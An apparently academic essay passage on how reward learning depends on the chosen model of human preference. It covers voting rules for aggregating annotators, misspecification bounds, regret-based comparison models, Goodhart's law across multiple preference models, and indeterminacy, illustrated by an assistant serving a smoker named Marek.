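| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although A still beats it by 60 to 40 and nobody prefers C to B. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent projects replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. Fitting then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). A comes first under this rule, so two routine ways of preparing the same data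 produce different winners.

Annotators can also gain by lying. If A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count one person's irrationality as hidden context too, so even a model of Marek alone can combine his conflicting answers as if by vote. If he answers nine questions during cravings for every one he answers on a quiet evening, and the software doesn't record which is which, 90% of the votes come from answers he gave during cravings.

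The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that a practical reward model, which can't score every answer independently, can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. It also reports that if everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and everyone follows the Boltzmann rule, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to b. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the choices of somebody who always picks the better answer don't show how much better it is. Nash learning from human feedback, which can choose a lottery over several answers instead of a single winner, keeps the worst-case ratio to about b/2. No rule that uses one comparison per person can do better when b is large.

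Asking each person for two comparisons helps more. Under some conditions on how values are structured, this reveals the whole distribution of preferences, and a designer can then pursue any goal she likes, but she has to choose one. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average value, but the first ranks higher if she multiplies people's values instead.

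### Justifying the procedure

A critic can ask why anyone should accept the Borda count, or voting at all. Any recognisably democratic procedure makes normative assumptions, such as that everyone's vote should count equally. Steingrüber and Baum point out that some of the people affected may reasonably reject these assumptions, which they call the bootstrapping problem. Gabriel also sees "the prospect of regress" when people have to choose a voting system, much as the dietician needed a standard for choosing standards. Robinson, in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, compares political solutions with ones that treat disagreement as evidence about moral truth. She argues that considerations such as safety and procedural justice can support both, so choosing between them means judging which is less morally risky.

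A defender can reply that people often agree about a procedure even when they can't agree about the result. Marek and his wife may disagree about smoking and still accept that neither should set up the shared assistant alone. They can also agree on the procedure before either knows whom it will favour.

This works well for the broad idea of a fair vote, but the details also matter. In the example with three answers, whoever put C on the list made B the winner. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can represent many opinions in its outputs while its categories and aggregation rules stay fixed, and that the people affected should be able to contest those too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that real institutions are unlikely to achieve complete procedural legitimacy, because some people have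 more power, expertise and information than others.

These are good reasons to expect an imperfect procedure, but they don't make all procedures equally arbitrary. A company that used the Borda count because it wanted broadly acceptable answers, and said so publicly, has given its users a reason they can dispute, unlike a company that didn't know its software contained a voting rule.

### Who may decide and what is true

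If a thousand users vote 900 to 100 that assistants should treat cravings as lapses, the company may be entitled to make that the default. But the vote doesn't change Marek or provide evidence about him. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, as when majorities have endorsed discrimination. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice.

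Whether Marek's impatience is a lapse is a question about one man, so a thousand strangers seem a poor choice of voters, even if there is no fact about it for them to get wrong.

A better reply is that a fair procedure can let Marek decide. The users could agree that each person decides how an assistant interprets their own cravings, except where other people breathe the smoke. This settles who may decide, but the assistant still has to work out what Marek has decided. It may reach different answers depending on whether it looks at his quiet evenings or his habits.

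Agreement is more useful for assumptions about several people at once. In the canteen that could serve only one dish, the winner depended on the b the engineer gave each diner. If the two diners had agreed beforehand to use the same b, the one who wanted doughnuts would have lost under a rule she had accepted, though she might still protest that she wanted doughnuts more than her choices showed.

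## How much depends on the choice

The two canteen diners had a reason to agree on b, because its value determined what they both ate. When only one of them was choosing, the doughnut ranked first whatever b was. If most cases were like the single diner's, an engineer could pick any sensible preference model and get nearly the same actions from the machine.

A preference model is misspecified when it does not match how people choose. Every usable model is misspecified to some degree, so the practical questions are how quickly the inferred reward function becomes less accurate as the mismatch grows, and whether some mismatches are harmless.

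### How fast the errors grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a machine that uses an assumed preference model to pick the reward function that makes a person's observed actions most probable. They measured the mismatch between the model and the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the probability that she makes a given choice and q is the probability the model assigns to it. If she takes a doughnut 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is about 0.02.

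They measured the error in the reward function by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters, the numbers that define the function. They did not measure the harm the machine would do, because in some environments a tiny error in the rewards leads to a huge difference in results, and nobody can put an upper limit on the harm without knowing where the machine will act. They also set aside underdetermination by assuming that the right model would lead to a single reward function.

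A worst-case theorem applies when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any preference model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but for whom the inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

An example in the paper's appendix, adapted here to a radio, shows how this can happen. Nora can set the volume anywhere from 0 to 1. The machine assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, sees her pick 1, and infers that she likes loud music. In fact she likes it quiet, but people who like it quiet are very strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings at the top of the dial. That range can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But the machine's only observation fell within it, so the machine gets her taste almost exactly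 backwards.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, since the oddity has to be exactly where the observed action is. It would also take very bad luck, because if the sliver is thin enough to keep Nora close to the model, her actions will almost never fall in it.

For less contrived people they prove a milder bound. Let d be the distance between the true and the inferred parameters, and D the mismatch when the model is given the true reward function. Then, on average,

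d² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c represents how sharply the model's fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones. With plenty of data, the inferred reward function fits the person's actions at least as well as the true one does. Its fit is better by at most D, because D is the entire shortfall in the true one's fit. If moving a distance d from the best parameters worsens the fit by at least (c/2)d², then (c/2)d² is at most D.

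The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out a second peak in the fit. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never lead her to pick vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid where the condition fails. Moving up is the best choice when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. An observer who sees someone move up therefore can't tell whether the parameter is low or high.

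Even where the condition holds, the formula can promise very little. For someone who is more impatient than the model assumes, the paper limits the mismatch to

D ≤ 2AR × |g - g*| / ((1 - g)(1 - g*))

where A is the number of available actions, R is the largest reward, and g and g* are the weights that the model and the person leave on a reward after one step of delay. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, g = 0.98 and g* = 0.95, the limit on D is 900. In the paper's own grid tests the reward parameter lay between 1 and 4, so the squared distance could never exceed 9 under any model, however bad. Most of the comfort therefore has to come from the experiments.

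In the grid tests, simulated people either headed for a goal worth 3 or stopped at a nearer place worth 1. Lava was in the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and had the machine infer the pad's position from how the player flew. They simulated pilots who misjudged the engines and others who were still learning, then recorded ten human players. The humans tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways.

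As the mismatch shrank, the error in the reward generally shrank too, and the researchers saw no sign that a small mismatch led to a terrible inference. This is good evidence that the volume-dial disaster is rare. However, the test with human players was gentle. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten players, then moved the machine's model step by step from a skilled pilot towards that imitation, so every step brought the model closer to the right answer. A real modeller might correct the players' mistake about gravity but leave a mistake about the engines in place, and end up further from the truth.

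The result is also consistent with the simulation by Shah and colleagues, in which noise in a person's choices ruined the inferences of a program that assumed near-optimal choice. Such a program gives each slip a tiny probability, so a few slips make D very large. D is the measure of mismatch that the bound uses, and it can be very large even when the mismatch looks trivial to a psychologist.

### Which mistakes are harmless

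Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the mismatches that leave the conclusion intact. They imagine a machine with unlimited data that settles on a reward function R′ satisfying

f(R′) = g(R)

where R is the true reward function, g represents how the person really turns rewards into behaviour, and f represents how the machine assumes she does. The inference succeeds if R′ is equivalent to R. They use two standards of equivalence. On the looser one, both reward functions have the same best policies, and on the stricter one, they rank all policies in the same order.

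Suppose that the model would give the right answer about anybody whom it described correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that it then tolerates a mismatch exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t is some change to the reward function that preserves equivalence. In other words, the person has to behave just as the model predicts for somebody with a different but equivalent reward function.

This explains why the choice of b was harmless for one diner. Changing b only rescales her utilities, which preserves their ranking. With two diners, preserving each person's ranking doesn't guarantee the same total. Whether a model includes temptation can change the ranking even for one person. At the kiosk, Marek behaves like somebody without temptation for whom a packet is worth 2.2, but the quitting aid's model values it at -5, and no change that preserves the ranking can turn one value into the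 other.

Skalse and Abate also list every change that passes the stricter standard. A modeller can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, or add reward for entering a state and subtract it for leaving, as with Nora's tram stop. He can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

Suppose Nora's bus is late half the time. One reward function gives 2 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one, and another gives 1 for either. Both give the bus an expected reward of 1, so if walking is worth 0.5, both rank the bus above walking. If every bus then starts running late, the first function ranks walking higher, while the second still ranks the bus higher. Choosing the wrong function can therefore be harmless until the buses become less punctual, and Nora's earlier behaviour would not have revealed the mistake.

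The test is all-or-nothing, so a mismatch fails it whether it swaps two nearly equal options or reverses everything Nora wants. Skalse and Abate account for the ambiguity but don't measure the size of errors. Hong and colleagues do, but they assume the ambiguity away. Someone also has to decide what counts as equivalent. Skalse and Abate suggest that if we know what the machine will compute from the reward function, we could choose a standard that fits that use. How much depends on the model would then depend partly on how the reward function is used.

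*Human irrationality*, the source of the optimist beside the hole, compares the effect of a person's irrationality on reward inference with the effect of modeling that irrationality wrongly. The researchers simulated several kinds of irrational people in randomly generated tasks and a driving task. They inferred each person's rewards once with the correct model of her irrationality and once with the Boltzmann rule. Using the wrong model impaired inference far more than the irrationalities did when they were modeled correctly.

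In one case, a person in a grid can see at most four steps ahead, and takes the prize at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top. A machine using the Boltzmann rule infers that the bottom prize must be nearly as good as the top one, or better. It would not infer this if it accounted for how far she could see.

An observer can therefore learn what a shortsighted person wants if he knows she is shortsighted. This makes the choice of model more important, but it doesn't help us choose when people disagree about what counts as irrational. Everyone can agree that the person in the grid failed to see the top prize, but Marek knows about his lungs, so people can disagree about whether he is irrational.

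### What people mean when they compare two clips

The models discussed so far differ over how people err. Models can also differ over what people are telling us when they answer a question. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. In nearly all of this work, the researchers assumed that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, as measured by the regret of the clip. When chance plays no part, this is

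regret = V(start) - (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that one could still collect from a given position.

For example, suppose a delivery van gets a reward of -1 for every square it crosses and 50 on arrival. It starts five squares from its destination, so V(start) = 45. In the first clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the second it drives two squares away. The rewards in each clip sum to -2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly split. After the first clip the van can still collect 47, so the regret is 45 - (-2 + 47) = 0. After the second it can collect only 43, so the regret is 4. Using the Boltzmann rule with b = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

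The two models also treat luck differently. If one clip shows somebody buying a winning lottery ticket, the summed-reward model favours that clip because of the prize, while the regret model counts the purchase as a bad decision with a lucky outcome.

Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Arriving earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and the roads had small costs. The players then compared pairs of clips. After removing players who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average -ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the player's answer, so lower scores are better. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62, and the regret model 0.57.

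The regret model did best, but these scores correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so neither model came close to predicting these players well.

How much this mattered for the learned reward functions depended on the amount of data. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but with between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. In a further test on 100 artificial delivery tasks, each model learned from answers that fitted it perfectly. The regret model did better at every dataset size, so describing people better isn't its only advantage. Answers based on regret also seem to contain more usable information.

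The summed-reward model caught up partly because the researchers had collected some of the data purely to improve its performance. Without that data, it did worse than driving at random. When two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes neither the difference between their sums nor the predicted answer. Comparing such clips therefore can't show whether the van loses 1 or earns 1 at each step, and if it earns 1, it does best by never arriving. The extra comparisons set clips that ended early against clips that didn't, which exposes the difference. So the choice of comparisons partly determined how much the choice of model mattered.

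A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people answer by regret while the machine assumes they add up rewards. According to Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the machine then learns, in effect, how far each move falls short of the best move available at that point. If it always picks the move with the highest score, it will drive perfectly well, even though it has the wrong model of the people who taught it.

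However, it has learned which moves are good on one particular map. As with Nora's bus, the mistake shows up only when circumstances change. If somebody closes the road, the old scores still favour driving towards it, whereas a machine that had learned that arriving is worth 50 could plan a detour.

### Making the model true

All of this work treats the way people answer as fixed and looks for a model that fits it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead picked a model and tried to make people's answers fit it, without changing what people wanted.

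The researchers tried three methods, mostly in the same delivery game. In the first, they showed participants each clip's sum of rewards or its regret beside the clip, but didn't tell them to use it. This method needs a known reward function, so it only shows what is possible in principle. In the second, they taught participants to work out one of these quantities and had them practise with feedback. A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a different game about a spaceship. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" and the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

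The table gives the share of comparisons that matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
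| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control groups already leaned towards regret, as Knox and colleagues would expect, so there was less room to push them further. The researchers suspect that participants who had to learn regret and then a new game were tired, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating.

Changing the question is the easiest method and the least predictable. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers tried to draw attention to where the van ended up by asking which path people would "prefer to start with". This wording produced no significant shift towards the intended model but a significant one towards the regret model.

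Each group had only nine or ten people, but the statistical tests treat several hundred comparisons as independent evidence, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also discarded the data of 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The large effects of display and training are still hard to dismiss, but the effect of the wording is much less certain.

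A preference model can describe people accurately and still be a poor one to learn a reward function from. Participants who were taught to add up rewards in the delivery game followed that model closely, yet the machine learned poorly from their answers, because most of the clips were random and too few of the pairs exposed the problem with the constant. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that did expose it.

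A preference model can be a convention that people agree to follow, rather than a discovery about how they already answer. A cross on a ballot paper means "for" because everyone has agreed that it does, and nobody needs a theory of the mind to read it. Similarly, if participants agree to answer by regret, and do so, the regret model of their answers is correct. The choice of convention can still be non-arbitrary, since a designer can pick the one that people find easiest or that needs the fewest questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that designers would have reasons to do this even if they had a perfect model of how people answer naturally.

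But this works only for answers that people give on request. Nobody can ask Marek to buy cigarettes according to a formula so that his assistant can infer his preferences more easily. Even for answers, the convention can build in the disputed assumption. Suppose the assistant asks him to compare a week of smoking with a week without it by how he will feel about each in a year. He can answer honestly, and the assistant's model of his answers will be correct. But wording the question this way gives his view next year priority over his craving today, and whether it should have priority was the point in dispute.

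People can also follow a rule they don't much believe in. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average rating was 4.2 among those who had learned to add up rewards and 6.3 among those who had learned regret, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. Each group had only ten people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a designer who wants people to endorse the model should ask whether they agree with it, as well as measure how often they follow it.

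### Comparing a chatbot's answers

In language model training, the difference between summed reward and regret mostly disappears, because an annotator usually compares two single answers and each counts as one step. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the main method of fine-tuning can be derived from either model. The difference would return if annotators compared whole sessions. For example, one assistant might click carelessly and find a cheap flight by luck, while another searches properly and finds nothing. An annotator who prefers the second session is probably judging the search, and a machine trained on the assumption that she was judging the result would misinterpret her preference.

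Other assumptions can make a large difference even for single answers. Horter and colleagues got a large gain by lowering b for suspect comparisons, but they deliberately used training data that favoured fallacies, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research by Lauren Treiman and others, who found that people often change their answers when they believe a machine will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it better norms. Neither model accounts for this. Someone who laughs at a cruel joke but marks it down is applying a standard for chatbots rather than reporting what she finds funny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think annotators usually apply such a standard.

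### Who supplied the right answer

Most of these studies could measure how wrong a model was only because the researchers had supplied the right answer. Hong and colleagues placed the landing pad, Knox and colleagues set the penalty for hitting a sheep, and Shah and colleagues wrote the rewards for their simulated people. The theorems also assume a true reward function. This approach is sensible, since nobody can calculate an error without a right answer to compare against, but it limits the findings to cases in which nobody disputes what the person wants.

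The players in the delivery game wanted the van to arrive because the instructions gave them that goal. None of them had resolved beforehand to avoid the destination and then given in to temptation on the way. The experiments show how well a machine can recover a goal from people who know what it is but judge it imperfectly. They provide much less evidence about people whose goals conflict or who haven't made up their minds.

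Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, on the grounds that they must have misunderstood the game or stopped paying attention. That was reasonable because the rules said that hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars. But a researcher studying smokers who removed everyone who preferred to smoke, on the same grounds, would be building his conclusion into the data.

The same problem arises with the two models of Marek that differ only on his impatience. A researcher could measure how differently the assistant would act under each model, but she would have to decide what Marek wants before she could say which model was wrong.

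## When acceptable models disagree

A researcher who can't say which model of Marek is wrong may be ignorant of a fact that would settle the question. Perhaps Marek does regard his impatience as a lapse, and nobody has asked him in the right way. The answer may instead be indeterminate, meaning that no fact about Marek, even about his brain, settles it.

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) illustrates the difference with a drunken promise. A woman may have promised at a party to vote for Mary for party president, but has since learned that Fred has better policies. In one version, she can't remember whether she promised. In another, she remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and it was borderline whether she was too drunk to commit herself. Asking the other guests could help her only in the first version. In the second, Williams notes, it would be odd to keep gathering evidence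 or hoping that she hadn't promised.

The difference also affects what Marek's assistant should do. If it just doesn't know what he wants, it should keep asking and put off anything irreversible. If what he wants is indeterminate, more questions won't uncover an answer (although they might create one), so the assistant needs some other way to choose.

### Ten models and two meals

Steiner imagines someone who has ten models of a person's taste in food and wants to find the best possible meal. One strange dish scores 2 out of 10 on nine of the models and 1,000 out of 10 on the tenth. His example includes no alternative, but we can add an ordinary meal that scores 7 on all ten models, so that a machine has two meals to choose between.

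| Rule for combining the ten scores | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Average minus a third of the standard deviation | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Steiner favours rules that give extra weight to the pessimistic scores or subtract a penalty for spread, because he doesn't want a machine to pursue a result that looks wonderful under one model but bad or meaningless under the others.

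Each cautious rule has faults. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so a dish that scored 9 on nine models and 6 on the tenth would lose to the ordinary 7. The median doesn't reflect how bad the bad scores are. If a dish scored 8 on six models and -1,000 on the other four, its median would be 8, and the machine would serve it.

The average depends on the units, as it does when the values belong to different people. If an engineer rescales every model so that the better of the two meals scores 10 and the worse one 0, the strange meal averages 1 and the ordinary meal 9, although no model has changed its ranking. Steiner lists comparing preferences across models among his unsolved problems.

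### Whether caution requires indeterminacy

Steiner thinks averaging would be right if exactly one of the ten models were true and we just didn't know which. If each were equally likely, the strange meal would offer a 10% chance of something worth 1,000, and the standard theory of rational choice would recommend taking it. A dislike of risk wouldn't change this, because on that theory the scores already include the person's attitude to risk. He concludes that his kind of caution makes sense only if there is no one true model.

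That seems too strong. Someone who believes in one true model doesn't have to give all ten the same probability. If p is the probability of the tenth model, the strange meal's average is

2 + 998p

This is below 7 whenever p is less than about 0.5%. A model that scores a dish 1,000 out of 10 looks broken, so even 0.5% may be too high.

She should be especially suspicious if the machine found the dish by searching. The highest-scoring recipe among a million is likely to be one that some model scores far too high. If she is careful, she will correct for this before averaging the models' scores, and she can also taste a little of the dish before deciding.

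Indeterminacy doesn't force anyone to be cautious either. A person who denies that any of the models is the true one could still average them, so that each influences the result in proportion to its scores. So a view about whether there is a true model doesn't by itself determine how to combine them.

Whether the disagreement reflects ignorance or indeterminacy does affect when the caution should end. If the models disagree about how the dish will taste, tasting it can settle the matter. It can't if the dish contains a drug that would make her blissful and indifferent to her friends, and only the tenth model counts this as an improvement. All ten models predict exactly what will happen, so observing the result gives no evidence for one over another. A machine that mistook this for ignorance would keep running tests, and might serve the dish because of a small, meaningless shift in its probabilities.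 A machine that assumed indeterminacy too early would stop asking her questions that she could easily have answered.

In practice, the machine can keep asking questions as long as a possible answer would favour one model over another. It doesn't need to determine whether a hidden fact remains after that, because no evidence it can obtain would reveal such a fact.

### Comparing models with each other

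The strange meal is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they optimise for it. If a school teaches only the hundred questions on a test, its pupils will score higher but learn less. In value learning, people usually apply the law by comparing the machine's estimate of a person's values with the true values. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart. He thinks this comparison makes the problem look hopeless, because every estimate is slightly wrong, hard optimisation magnifies the error, and nobody can look up the true values to check.

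His alternative, Relative Goodhart, does not rely on true values. The machine compares one reasonable model of a person with other reasonable models, and it behaves badly if it pushes the world into a state where they disagree. The strange meal is suspect because it scores 2 on nine models and 1,000 on the other, which the machine can detect without outside help. According to *Goodhart*, the whole idea that people have preferences breaks down in situations where all the models disagree, and there is no indescribable paradise to be found there.

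This makes the problem easier to work on, but a machine can compare only the models it has. If all ten left out a drug's effect on friendship, they would all rate a terrible meal highly.

Steiner calls the range of situations in which the models roughly agree a domain of validity. Newton's mechanics has one too, since it is reliable only well below the speed of light. The models have to agree about preferences, not just behaviour. The kiosk at Marek's tram stop is therefore outside the domain, because a packet of cigarettes is worth 2.2 on one model of him and -5 on another. Steering him away from the kiosk isn't a safe option for the assistant either, since on the first model it ought to leave him alone. The advice to stay inside the domain is useful only when some available option is inside it.

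A commenter on *Goodhart* raises a similar objection, that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. Models don't always disagree about unfamiliar options, since a dish that nobody has ever cooked could score 8 on all ten. But fitting the same past meals doesn't ensure that models agree on new ones, so we should expect more disagreement as life becomes stranger. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this problem, because the world changes anyway.

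Another reader questioned whether Steiner had shown that true values don't exist. Steiner had listed choices involved in any inference about a person, such as which physical system to count as the person and what to do when she is inconsistent. The reader replied that these choices make good values hard, but not impossible, to find. Steiner answered that he was mainly arguing against assuming that everyone has a utility function that we can use to grade the machine.

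The reader is right about the logic. If preferences are hard to infer, that shows they are underdetermined by the evidence. To show they are indeterminate, we would also have to show that the choices stay open even when all the facts are known. This is plausible for some of Marek's wants, but Steiner's list doesn't prove it. The reader also pointed out that Goodhart's law describes a problem that arises even in the best case, where a target exists. If machines tend to miss that target, removing it doesn't obviously help.

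### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong also denies that human value has a true essence, but he wants machines to behave more like ordinary learners. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending those concepts to a new situation.

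A concept can have one natural successor or several. Physicists kept a recognisable version of their concept of energy after relativity. The everyday idea of hotness, as in "It's hot today", leads both to the physicist's definition of temperature, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how heat feels.

Armstrong and his colleagues published a test of this for image classifiers. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so the labels don't determine whether the classifier should go by the expression or the word. When given a smiling face marked "sad", the classifier should detect the mismatch and produce both candidates.

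It isn't obvious how a machine should choose which candidates to consider. Suppose the training pictures show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could sort the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of a single 0, and there are hundreds of such features. Armstrong proposes looking at new, unlabeled pictures. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the upper and lower digits no longer match, so those are the features to consider. A designer could choose preference models in the same way, by including those that differ over situations the machine will encounter.

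Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises a more awkward case, in which someone wants a high bank balance but, under a rival model, will want a low one as soon as Bitcoin's ledger reaches a certain length. Both models fit everything he has done so far. Armstrong would ignore the reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it, just as scientists ignore the theory that emeralds will turn blue next year. This rule is reasonable for bank balances, but it doesn't help with Marek, because his behaviour contains plenty of hints for both models.

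When several extrapolations remain acceptable, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Across the ten models, the ordinary meal totals 19.5 and the strange meal 13.1. Logarithms grow so slowly that the strange meal would need a score of more than 550,000 on the tenth model to have the higher total. Armstrong expects such rules to produce tolerable compromises. Most people have no definite view about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but few of the answers they might give lead to a world without art or without people.

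He calls the method a placeholder and accepts that it fails when values are directly opposed. A machine can combine the goals of making paperclips and human flourishing by producing more of both, but it can't do this with flourishing and suffering. Marek's two models conflict in this way over the packet, though they may agree about nearly everything else.

Armstrong also wants the process to be one that "could be Bayesian in retrospect", meaning that somebody who knew the final values could describe each earlier step as learning about them from evidence. He thinks machines that simply replace one goal with another run into trouble, and he cites theorems to that effect. On his view, a machine should behave as if it were ignorant of a fact, even though no such fact existed when it started. This may well keep its behaviour consistent, but the description becomes available only at the end, so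 the machine can't use it to choose a successor to a concept today.

### Judgement calls that bind

Williams surveys several ways to choose an action when it is indeterminate what one ought to do. One is to say that indeterminacy is a form of ignorance. Some philosophers think there is an exact shade at which blue ends, although nobody could find it. If they are right, we can use the same rule for indeterminacy as for ignorance.

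Another approach treats truth as a matter of degree and recommends the act that is permissible to the highest degree. If we measure a claim's degree of truth by the share of acceptable models on which it is true, "the ordinary meal is better" is true to degree 0.9. The machine therefore serves the ordinary meal, and would still do so if the 1,000 were a billion.

On the theory that Williams has developed himself, the agent has to make up her mind. She may choose X as long as

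it is not determinately impermissible to choose X

Applied to preference models, the theory excludes an option only if it is wrong on every acceptable model. The machine may therefore serve the strange meal, because it is the best option on the tenth model. This makes the theory much more permissive than Steiner's caution.

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, adds that a good agent avoids such choices when she can, and prefers an option that is determinately permissible. For instance, someone who has promised a bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon. Whether this principle favors the ordinary meal depends on the standard a meal must meet. If any meal that scores at least 5 will do, the ordinary meal passes on all ten models and the strange meal passes on only one. If the machine must serve the best meal, neither passes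 on all ten.

Williams, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, thinks it is a mistake to treat these cases as ties and toss a coin. Suppose a box of goods would do 20 units of good at an arts charity or 25 at a charity for the homeless, and that the proper weight for the arts is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remaining weight on relieving suffering. At 0.4, the arts charity scores 8 and the homeless charity 15. At 0.6, they score 12 and 10. One extra point would settle a real tie. Here, an extra point for the arts makes the scores 9 to 15 and 13 to 10, so which charity scores higher still depends on the weight.

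The choice also commits the agent, unlike a coin toss. If she gives to the arts charity, she has acted on a weight of at least 0.56, so she can't consistently act on a weight of 0.4 next week. An assistant that ignored this commitment could leave Marek worse off according to every model. Suppose it follows one model on Monday and pays for a course on quitting smoking, then follows the other on Tuesday and orders a carton of cigarettes. If the course doesn't benefit people who keep smoking, ordering only the carton would have been better according to both models, because Marek would have kept the fee.

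Williams argues that no neutral person can condemn a choice of this kind, because condemning it means taking a side on the open question. Someone who has taken the other side can still object. The agent also has to admit that her way of deciding was unreliable, since it could just as easily have led her to the opposite choice. Williams uses this to explain why people feel anguish over such decisions when a lot is at stake. A machine needn't feel anguish, but its designer can still make it leave the question open until it has to act.

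All this concerns people who make up their own minds. If the assistant decides for Marek, he has to live by someone else's judgement on a question about himself. Williams's argument doesn't give the assistant the authority to decide for him, so Marek should decide where he can.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Models can also agree about what to do but disagree about why. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann studies this situation in ethics. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if it has the best outcome. A consequentialist can count a rights violation as a very bad outcome, and keep adjusting her theory this way until it gives the same verdicts as a rival theory based on duties. Under both theories, it is then wrong for a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, but the theories give incompatible explanations of why.

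Baumann compares moral underdetermination with scientific theories that fit the same data, and distinguishes it from cases where the right act is indeterminate. The verdicts can be clear and still not show which theory is correct. The main challenge in *Skeptical Repercussions* (Baumann, 2025) is about what we can know, not what the theories mean. *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (Baumann, 2022) had already used this challenge against moral realism.

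A machine that only has to act can tolerate this kind of disagreement as long as the verdicts match in every situation it will meet. Baumann's explanation of how moral theories came to agree gives reason to doubt that they always will. *Looking Back and Ahead*, the book's closing chapter, tentatively suggests that theorists spent decades revising their theories to avoid counterexamples. Many also used reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

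Engineers can tune preference models in much the same way, until each one gives sensible answers about familiar cases. Agreement produced by this tuning is weak evidence about untested cases. So if all ten models give a 7 to an ordinary meal and an 8 to a dish unlike anything the person has eaten, the 7 deserves more trust.

### Choosing within what is left open

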